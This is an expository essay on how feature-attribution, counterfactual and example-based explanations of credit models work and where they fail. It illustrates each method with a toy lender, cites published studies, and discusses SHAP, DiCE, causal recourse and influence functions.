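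The model in that case was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, which adds up weighted features. The cut-off alone was enough to create the problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for decisions, but they say they aren't condemning importance weights, which were designed to explain a model's predictions. Their objection matters much less to an engineer who wants to know what drives a risk estimate than to an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected.

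### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) go further and question what attributions reveal about the score itself. For example, can an applicant who knows only that her income has an attribution of −2 conclude that earning slightly more would help?

Two hypothetical lenders score applicants the same way except for income. At the first, every extra thousand in income adds half a point. At the second, the score falls by 1 point as income rises from 36 to 38 thousand, then climbs by 3 points between 38 and 40 thousand. At both lenders, an income of 36 thousand is worth 2 points less than the baseline income of 40 thousand, so its attribution is −2. A small raise would increase the applicant's score at the first lender but lower it at the second, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

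The main theorem generalises this example. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Imagine any test that looks only at the attribution and decides between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, such as "rising" and "falling". The test's specificity is its worst-case chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

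specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing. The result applies to recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature, and to detecting spurious features, where an engineer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The proof resembles the comparison of the two lenders. Completeness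 ties the attribution to the model's behaviour at the baseline, so changing the model far from the applicant can give the attribution any desired value without changing anything near her.

To test whether the worst cases arise in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

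These experiments don't show how badly SHAP does in lending, because they used neural networks, while British financial firms most often use gradient-boosted trees. A lender can also require its model never to lower a score when income rises, which would rule out a model like the second lender's above. Applicants would then know which way to change their income, but still not by how much.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For a specific question, such as what clearing the missed payment would do, a practitioner only has to change that input and run the model again. Open-ended questions take more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of the cases where it does, with no false alarms. This guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change.

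### Baselines and correlated features

Attributions also change with the baseline. Here is the toy applicant's refusal again, measured against three baseline applicants, all with an income of 40.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt ratio 30, no missed payments | 60 | −2 | −12 | −10 |
| Debt ratio 30, one missed payment | 55 | −2 | −17 | 0 |
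| Debt ratio 42, no missed payments | 54 | −2 | −1 | −15 |

All three rows are correct. The debt ratio is the main reason for the refusal in the first two and hardly matters in the third, where the baseline applicant already has a debt ratio high enough to trigger the penalty. A lender could steer attention towards or away from a feature by choosing the baseline, without changing the model or making a false statement.

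The effect can be just as large with real loans. One refused Lending Club applicant had asked for $12,372 more than the average borrower and earned $15,065 less. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also compared the applicant with what they would expect of approved applicants with similar characteristics. By that comparison, the applicant had asked for only $1 more but earned $32,926 less. The loan amount was no longer a reason for the refusal, which left only income. They suggest that comparison with the average might suit an investor deciding which loans to fund, while comparison with similar people might suit the applicant.

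Correlated features complicate the choice further. To measure the effect of income, Kernel SHAP normally combines one person's income with another person's debts and loan amount, which can produce applicants who couldn't exist. The training data contains no one like them, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. The alternative is to fill in absent features with values typical of people who share the applicant's known features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but as Bilodeau and colleagues note, it can give a large score to a feature the model doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

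Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using realistic combinations of feature values, then proposed assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation. Tree SHAP can compute either version. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when features are independent, so two teams can report different SHAP values for the same model and applicant.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) shows how a correlated feature can hide others. Pratama and Tseng trained models on 32,581 loan applications. In a logistic regression, the interest rate and a record of past default were among the strongest predictors of default. In a more accurate model that combined five others, SHAP ranked the interest rate twelfth of 17 features and past default sixteenth. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan's grade, an internal rating from A to G that already reflects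 both and came second in the ranking. A list of the model's top features would be accurate about the model but could easily mislead an applicant, because it would leave out past defaults even though they had affected the applicant's grade.

They also measured how often each feature's score had the same sign across 100 applicants. For income, the more common sign appeared in only 53% of cases, which they call close to a coin flip and treat as a sign of instability. But a perfectly stable model could produce a similar figure. At the toy lender, income gets a positive score for everyone who earns more than 40 and a negative score for everyone who earns less, so if half the applicants were on each side, the share would be 50%. The figure is a good reason not to write "income raises risk" in a general description of the model, but it doesn't show that the sign is wrong for any particular applicant.

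### When methods disagree

Each method depends on so many choices that different methods are unlikely to agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

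Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when scoring patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's steepness over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

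Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. At the toy lender, one more missed payment lowers the score by 5 points and one more percentage point in the debt ratio lowers it by half a point, so a method that measures steepness ranks missed payments first. The Shapley values rank the debt ratio first because it is 14 percentage points above the baseline. In the data on defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures steepness, and disagreed strongly with integrated gradients, which measures a contribution relative to a baseline. This pattern suggests that the disagreement comes more from differences in what the methods measure than from errors in their results.

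LIME and SHAP also ranked features differently in Pratama and Tseng's study. Eight features appeared in both lists of the ten most important overall, but their order matched only loosely, with a correlation of 0.43 that could easily be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. LIME's ranking came from 50 applicants and SHAP's from 100, so differences between the samples may have contributed.

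Practitioners have no settled way to choose between methods. Krishna and colleagues showed a second group pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of their responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They picked Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This would reduce some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Someone who had only the scores still couldn't tell apart the two lenders with the same attribution for income.

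### What the scores are good for

Feature scores are most useful as a check on what a model relies on. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten had used scores averaged over many cases, although the researchers hadn't set out to ask about them. The developers used the averages to see whether the top features matched their expectations, to decide what to investigate, and to tell colleagues what a model had learned. One called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary" but said they could still show whether a model was relying on reasonable features. The researchers recruited partly among people who had contributed to the SHAP software or blogged about it, so their sample probably overstates how common the practice is.

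Organisation B used such a check to find a fault in its detector for raised cheeks. Heatmaps showed that the detector relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, and engineers could see that this was wrong without precise scores.

The dummy axiom supports using these scores to detect a forbidden feature, but not to rule one out. If a model ignores a feature completely, the feature's exact Shapley value, computed with fixed baseline values, is zero. A clearly non-zero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere between the baseline and the applicant. But a score can also be zero when the model does use the feature. An applicant to the toy lender with an income of exactly 40 gets a zero for income, although the lender uses income for everyone.

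Averaging over many applicants makes a false zero less likely, since few features are at the baseline for everybody. The usual average ignores signs, so positive and negative scores don't cancel out. But a feature that matters a lot to a few people can still get a low average. If a feature lowers the scores of 1% of applicants by 40 points and doesn't affect the rest, its average is 0.4, well below that of a feature that moves everyone's score by 2 points.

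Because the scores add up, an analyst can combine those for ten measures of debt into one figure for debt as a whole, and can be sure that the scores account for the whole gap from the baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues criticize importance weights but also credit them with working for any model. A bank can replace its model and keep the same style of explanation, and staff can read the explanations without knowing how the model works.

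Okeson and colleagues tested a remedy for the weakness of averages by showing seven of the developers several feature rankings for the same model side by side, each based on a different summary of the scores. One ranking used the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores, which would put the rare 40-point feature at the top. The developers became less certain that they understood the model as they noticed how much its behaviour varied between cases. They also worried that comparing the rankings would take too long, since they valued tools like SHAP for quick impressions.

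## How counterfactual explanations work and what hinders their deployment

A counterfactual explanation gives the toy applicant something her feature scores couldn't: a change that would get her the loan. To find one, the lender's software searches through altered versions of her application for one that the model would approve. She has an income of 36 thousand, a debt ratio of 44 and one missed payment, and her score of 36 is 14 points short. Any of these changes would be enough:

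- a debt ratio of 36
- an income of 64
- no missed payment
- an income of 40 together with a debt ratio of 40

All four answers are correct, so accuracy can't settle which one she should see. The lender, or whoever wrote its software, has to choose.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the altered input that is closest to the real one. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model. Their search does the reverse, holding the model fixed and adjusting the applicant's data x to get an altered version x′ that minimises

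λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered applicant, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the original and altered applicants. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the applicant. The software finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

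This works well for neural networks, because the software can use the slope of the output to work out which way to change the inputs. Many British financial firms use tree models, which need a different kind of search because their output changes only in jumps.

Any search also needs a common scale for thousands of income and percentage points of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

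d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose three lenders all use the toy formula but have different customers. The distances to three of the answers are then as follows.

| Typical spread among customers (MAD) | Debt ratio 36 | Income 64 | Income 40 and debt ratio 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 5, debt ratio 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Income 10, debt ratio 5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Income 28, debt ratio 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

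The first lender would tell her to cut her debts, the second to cut her debts a little and earn a little more, and the third to earn 28 thousand more. The applicant and the model are the same in every row. The table leaves out the missed payment because, if more than half of the customers have never missed one, its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) make the same objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In their example, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The applicant needs a measure of the money, time or effort each change would require of her, which the training data doesn't contain.

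A poor choice of distance can also produce absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change that would move each prediction to the average. With plain squared distances, a student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible jump in grades counted as a short distance. With each distance divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the same student needed only a better exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3.

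### Ruling out answers nobody can use

The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so a lender might set its software to keep that feature fixed. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) builds such limits into the search. Someone lists the features that people can change, the steps in which they can change them and how difficult each step is. The software then uses integer programming, a standard technique for choosing among combinations of discrete steps, to find the easiest combination that leads to approval. If there isn't one, the software proves that the applicant has no route to approval, whereas a search that merely fails might have missed one. The method is fast, but the guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

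Fixing a feature can rule out an explanation the applicant needs. If the missed payment is a mistake in her file, "with no missed payment, we would have approved you" is the most useful of the four answers, because it tells her what to dispute. Wachter and colleagues count contesting a decision among the main purposes of counterfactuals, along with understanding it and getting a better one next time. A lender could run one search over every feature, so that the applicant can check her record, and another limited to changes she can make.

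The same problem arises with race. In the law-school example, the nearest counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A lender that excludes race from the search would never see such a counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues worry that explanations built around easy changes could hide the role of fixed characteristics and persuade people that they controlled the outcome. Even when the search includes race, a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores it.

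A counterfactual explanation can also combine changes that are possible individually but never occur together. Software can check candidates against the training data, and experts can add rules, for example that nobody's years of employment can exceed her working life. Bhatt and colleagues found that this was hard in practice and that many existing methods made crude approximations or returned the closest real case with a different outcome. A real case is certainly possible, but it may differ greatly from the applicant's, and a bank that sent it to her would be disclosing another customer's data.

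Fernández-Loría and colleagues narrow the search by asking which pieces of evidence the decision depended on. Their software replaces features with default values, such as the average, and looks for the smallest sets of features that change the decision when replaced. If the defaults are the toy lender's baseline values, the applicant gets two explanations, her debt ratio and her missed payment, because replacing either one leads to approval, while replacing her income alone doesn't. This method takes far fewer trials than testing every possible value, but it doesn't show how far her debt ratio would have to fall.

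Most methods also favour sparse answers, which change few features. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend already encourages this. Sparse answers are easier to read, but they aren't always easier to carry out. Changing only her debt ratio, to 36, might be harder for her than making the smaller changes to income and debt in the fourth answer.

Another option is to show her several answers and let her choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a free software package, DiCE, that searches for a whole set at once. As *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out, DiCE minimises

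average error + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity.

The error is the gap between the model's prediction for each answer and the desired outcome. The diversity term is zero when two answers are identical and grows as they move apart. Someone has to choose the number of answers and the two weights. DiCE's default weights are 0.5 for closeness and 1 for diversity, according to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). In that paper's tests, all of DiCE's answers on two credit datasets changed the model's prediction. On hospital triage data, the share varied between 68% and 99% across five settings, so a hospital would have to check each answer before showing it. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds constraints that make the answers more stable, but explaining some models then takes longer.

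Giving several counterfactuals also keeps people from mistaking one sufficient change for a required one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one kind of sufficient reason. An applicant who hears only about the debt ratio may conclude that she has to lower it by 8 percentage points, when a smaller reduction combined with a modest raise would also be enough.

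### From changed features to actions

None of these remedies accounts for how a person's features affect each other. The answer "an income of 64" assumes that the toy applicant's debts would grow with her income, since a raise would otherwise lower her debt ratio.

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes an approach by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera that looks for the smallest action instead of the nearest altered input. It needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the features influence one another. The software simulates an action, computes its effects on the other features while holding the person's remaining circumstances fixed, and runs the lender's model on the result. For the toy applicant, one equation is enough: debt ratio = 100 × debt payments ÷ income. The smallest raise that gets her the loan is then 3.8 thousand instead of 28 thousand.

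The calculation can be wrong if the equations are. Suppose she has to buy a car to reach the better-paid job, and the car loan costs 80 a month. Even with an income of 40 thousand, her debt ratio would be 42, the penalty would still apply, and she would score 39. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can lead to recommendations that don't work, and that the true model is rarely known. One of its proposals is to estimate an action's effect on people similar to the applicant, which requires less causal knowledge but is less specific to her.

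Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. One of their examples predicts diabetes risk from measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they thought it would be extremely difficult to model how these depend on each other and to explain that model to the public. They also argued that a causal model is unnecessary for finding errors in a record, since correcting one wrong entry doesn't change the others. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check data, but a weaker defence of using them to give advice.

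Barocas and colleagues give an example in which advice fails for this reason. A model uses income and length of employment, and a refused applicant learns from the explanation that he needs to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, so he needs less extra income than the explanation specified. Waiting six months may be easy for some applicants but useless to those who need the money sooner.

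### Who sees counterfactuals in practice

The only counterfactual deployment in the 2020 interviews was the Medicare project, at an organisation that Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation C. The organisation hoped to explain to applicants how to correct their mistakes, but at the time its machine-learning engineers were the ones using the explanations. They measured how much an application had to change, on average, before the model's decision changed. They compared models on this average to test how fragile each one was, since a fragile model's decisions flip after tiny changes.

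Organisation C, the only one with a working system, had software that worked with any model and produced several counterfactuals in one run. The software used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeated selection and mutation. The organisation replaced a slow version of the algorithm with a faster one, but this kind of search can't guarantee that it has found the nearest counterfactual. The organisation used its training data to guide the search towards realistic cases. It also built an interface where domain experts could enter constraints, because it needed them to say which changes made sense.

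Members of the public can use a related tool, the simulator. In 2014, the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects. Barocas and colleagues point to a commercial version, the Credit Score Simulator from the personal-finance company Credit Karma. Users of a simulator have to search for a sufficient change themselves. If the toy lender offered one, the applicant might try a debt ratio of 40, see a score of 48 and give up, although another 4 percentage points would be enough. A credit score is also only one factor a lender may consider, so a better simulated score doesn't guarantee a loan.

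*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) reviews several more elaborate tools for analysts. Google's What-If Tool lets users alter a case and see how the prediction changes in tables and charts. DECE displays several counterfactuals as sequences of steps, and VICE lets users choose which features may change. Meulemeester and colleagues point out that people have to learn to operate these tools, which makes them a poor fit for someone who has just received a refusal letter. They also report that researchers had proposed more than 300 ways to generate counterfactuals, so a shortage of algorithms probably doesn't explain why so few deployments are known.

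### What a lender takes on by giving advice

SHAP scores describe a prediction that the model has already made, so an engineer can produce them without deciding what an applicant is able to change. A counterfactual sent to an applicant also has implications for her next application, which can create problems for the lender.

The model may change before she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession or when borrowers change their behaviour. Suppose the toy lender raises its cut-off from 50 to 52 while the applicant is paying down her debts. She reaches a debt ratio of 36, scores 50 and is refused again. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to this because it lies right at the cut-off. If the lender set her a target score of 54 to leave some room, she would need a debt ratio of 28, which is twice the reduction.

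Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people who received advice based on it, or agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. Either would make the advice dependable, but the lender would sometimes have to lend to people its newer model classifies as bad risks. The contract would also have to specify what else must stay the same, such as the number of missed payments. A lender that doesn't want this obligation can say that the explanation describes only the past decision, though the applicant may still read it as a promise.

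Another worry is that applicants could game the explanations. The toy applicant could pay off a bank loan with money from a relative who doesn't report the debt, which would lower her recorded debt ratio without making her any more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as one more case of the gap between features and actions, since the applicant changes the feature in a way the lender didn't have in mind. A lender could prevent gaming only by using features that people can't improve without becoming more likely to repay, and such features are hard to find.

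Explanations can also reveal the model. If the toy lender offered a simulator that displayed scores, a competitor could learn the main formula by entering the baseline applicant and three others who each differ from her in one feature. Finding the extra penalty would take a few more entries. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals protect trade secrets well as long as the lender limits how many it gives out. That limit conflicts with the best remedies for unsuitable advice, which are to give applicants more counterfactuals or let them explore. Three organisations in the 2020 interviews raised privacy concerns about explanations, which can sometimes expose the training data as well as the model.

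Even stable advice can be bad for the person who follows it. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance, but a lender's explanation tells him to stay longer in his current one. They also point out that outcomes other than approval matter. A borrower who wants a low interest rate may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan, but not that a different change would have got her a cheaper one. The lender chooses which rate to explain and could choose the most profitable.

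Some models also raise the score as a feature increases over one range and lower it over another. A model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the recommended value ends up worse off. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases, as it does in the toy lender's model.

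A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about applicants' health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. They recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. They also call for research on what people do with such advice, including records of the steps earlier applicants took to get approved.

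### Which answers people prefer

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 online workers 20 invented loan refusals, each with two routes to approval. One route was nearer by unweighted distance, and the other was nearer when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the route with the smaller unweighted distance in 63.81% of cases.

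Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence against plain distance. It is at least as strong as evidence against expert guesses, since plain distance beat the researchers' weights by almost two to one. Participants' comments suggest why the weights did poorly. One participant preferred moving from a private-sector to a government job over asking for a smaller loan, the opposite of what the researchers had assumed.

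In a second study, 41 people each compared 25 pairs of routes, and the researchers used the choices to estimate weights for how difficult each person found each kind of change. In a later session, participants preferred the route that matched their own weights over the one with the smaller unweighted distance 80.2% of the time. They also had firm limits. One ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments, and another couldn't raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Whether the target was a round number made no difference.

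These people were imagining a refusal, and the researchers recruited many of them through student mailing lists and personal contacts. A model that discards routes beyond a person's limits and then picks the easiest remaining one correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had designed it using the same data. The finding about limits is the easiest to apply. A lender can't expect every refused applicant to complete 25 comparisons, but it can ask applicants what they can't change and leave those changes out of the search.

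Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others for careless answers. In one counterfactual, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. Feasibility (whether a person could make the change) and trust (defined here as the belief that the change would bring about the promised result) predicted satisfaction best. On a six-point scale, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness.

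The same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on every quality. The study therefore doesn't prove that making an answer more feasible would make people more satisfied. It suggests that lenders shouldn't treat brevity as the main goal, because ratings of complexity were largely independent of the other qualities. If trust matters as much as it appears to, a lender that retrains its model without honouring earlier advice would undermine one of the things people value most.

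Some applicants may find it more useful to hear which changes wouldn't help. A semi-factual explanation describes a change that leaves the decision the same, such as "Even if you lowered your debt ratio to 40, we would still refuse you." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) presents a method that also gives a reason, by identifying another feature whose influence grows as the first one changes. In its example, a man with a credit score of 550 gets a $20,000 loan and learns that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score was good enough. People in the paper's user studies preferred explanations that included the reason to plain "even if" ones. A lender also has a commercial interest in telling a customer that he can borrow three times as much, which is the kind of self-serving choice that worried Barocas and colleagues.

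### Turning counterfactuals into feature scores

SHAP and LIME produce charts, while a counterfactual is usually presented as a list of values to change. Meulemeester and colleagues consider this a serious disadvantage and propose scoring each change within a counterfactual. In their example, a refused credit-card applicant would have been approved at age 28 instead of 20 and with a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200. Their CounterShapley method applies the Shapley calculation to the difference between the real applicant and the approved version, and attributes 53.3% of the improvement to salary and 46.7% to age. A simpler method makes the most helpful change first, then the next, and records the gain at each step. Both methods work with any counterfactual, including impractical ones like this, which would require the applicant to wait eight years.

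Using the approved version of the applicant as the baseline removes one arbitrary choice from SHAP and limits the scores to features that matter for the decision. For the toy applicant's fourth answer, an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 40, the debt ratio accounts for 12 of the 14 points gained and income for 2. Income would look negligible in an ordinary list of scores, but here the reader knows that both changes are necessary, because the method assumes a counterfactual from which no change can be dropped. Calculating the scores also takes little computation, since it involves only the changed features. But the lender still has to choose the counterfactual first.

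*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* generates a set of counterfactuals with DiCE and scores each feature by how often it changes across the set. The scores were stable when the weight on diversity was reduced from 1 to 0.25, with correlations above 0.96 on all four datasets. For the toy applicant's four counterfactuals, this method would give debt ratio and income 50% each and the missed payment 25%, whereas their Shapley values were −12, −2 and −10 respectively. Income ranks much higher because the method counts the ways she could get approved rather than the points she lost. If the lender excluded changes to the past, the missed payment would score zero, even though it contributed to the refusal.

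## How example-based explanations work and where they fail

An example-based explanation would show the toy applicant other people's histories instead of a list of scores or a target to reach. She has an income of 36, a debt ratio of 44 and one missed payment. Suppose the lender has records of three past borrowers.

| Past borrower | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
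| Ana | 35 | 45 | 1 | Defaulted |
| Ben | 38 | 43 | 1 | Repaid |
| Cara | 36 | 47 | 2 | Defaulted |

A lender could choose which past borrowers to show an applicant by how closely they resemble the applicant, or by how much their records affected the model. The toy lender's formula was not trained on past borrowers, so that lender can choose only by resemblance.

### Who counts as similar

A nearest-neighbour search measures the distance from the applicant to every past borrower and returns the closest ones. The simplest distance adds up the differences between the applicant's features and the borrower's. Ana differs from the applicant by 1 in income and 1 in debt ratio, so her distance is 2. Ben's distance is 3 and Cara's is 4. If the lender shows the applicant her two nearest neighbours, Ana and Ben, she sees one person who defaulted and one who repaid.

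Now suppose the lender's database stores income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Ana's distance becomes 1,001 and Ben's 2,001, while Cara, whose income is the same as the applicant's, stays at 4. The two nearest neighbours are now Cara and Ana, who both defaulted.

Software can also combine the examples into an estimate. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, describe a basic way of doing this, which weights each past outcome y by the person's similarity ρ to the new case:

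estimate = Σ (ρ × y) / Σ ρ

If similarity is 1 divided by distance and a default counts as 1, the default risk estimated from the three borrowers is 69% when income is measured in thousands of dollars and 99.8% when it is measured in dollars.

Dividing each difference by the feature's typical spread, as in a counterfactual search, removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't determine how many percentage points of debt are as serious as a missed payment. No weighting would put Ben ahead of Ana, though, because Ana is at least as close to the applicant as Ben is on every feature.

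A prototype is a typical case that represents a group. One method picks the member with the smallest total distance to the others. That member is Ana if income is measured in thousands of dollars and Cara if it is measured in dollars. An applicant who is unlike the prototype learns little from it about her own case. But the lender can choose a prototype in advance and show the same one to everybody, so it only has to check one record and ask one person for permission.

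The applicant would probably find Ben the most interesting of the three, but his record could easily mislead her. He repaid with an income only 2 thousand higher than hers and a debt ratio 1 point lower, so she may conclude that small improvements would get her approved. But the formula gives Ben's details a score of 37.5, and the cut-off is 50. His record could be more useful to a loan officer, because it suggests that the model refuses some people who would repay.

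The current formula would refuse Ana and Cara too, so all three must have borrowed under an earlier policy. A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, so the longer it refuses applicants like this one, the older the most similar examples in its records become.

### Which training cases affected the output

The direct way to measure how much one record affected a trained model is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. A lender with a million records would have to train a million more models to measure every record this way. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of each deletion without retraining.

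A very simple model could predict the same default risk for everyone, the average of past outcomes. Trained on Ana, Ben and Cara, it predicts 67%. Without Ben it would predict 100%, a rise of 33 percentage points. The influence function estimates a rise of 22 points because it divides by the number of cases (3), while the exact calculation divides by one fewer (2). With thousands of cases the difference is negligible. Deleting Ana changes the applicant's prediction exactly as much as deleting Cara does, no matter how closely either of them resembles the applicant.

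For models with many parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, Koh and Liang's formula is

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z).

z is the training case and z′ is the case to explain. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case, and ∇L, the gradient, lists how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, one case can shift the parameters only a little, because moving them far would raise the average loss too much. Multiplying the inverse of H by the gradient for z gives the estimated shift, apart from its sign. Multiplying that shift by the gradient for z′ gives the estimated change in the loss on z′.

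A positive result means that giving z more weight would make the model more wrong about z′. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training cases, estimates the effect of deleting z. Some authors reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that deleting the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

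Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining models that recognise handwritten digits. The estimates closely matched the real changes for a logistic regression. For a neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation was 0.86, although that network had only 2,616 parameters.

They also showed that the training images that influence a prediction most don't always resemble the image being classified. They trained two models to tell dogs from fish and examined a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. In a model that compared raw pixels, training images that looked very different from the picture had almost no influence, but in a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. If a lender explained a customer's loan decision by citing a case with the opposite outcome, she would probably think the lender had made a mistake.

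Influence can still be very useful to an engineer. In another experiment, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. Three of the four who remained had been readmitted to hospital, and the resulting model made wrong predictions for many other children. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers computed influences for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The fault was in which patients the data included, which a list of feature scores would not have shown.

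### Why the inverse Hessian is costly

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Inverting it takes on the order of a billion billion operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by approximating the product of its inverse and the gradient for z′ in many small steps. But a company would have to repeat those steps for each new customer, then compare the result with every training case.

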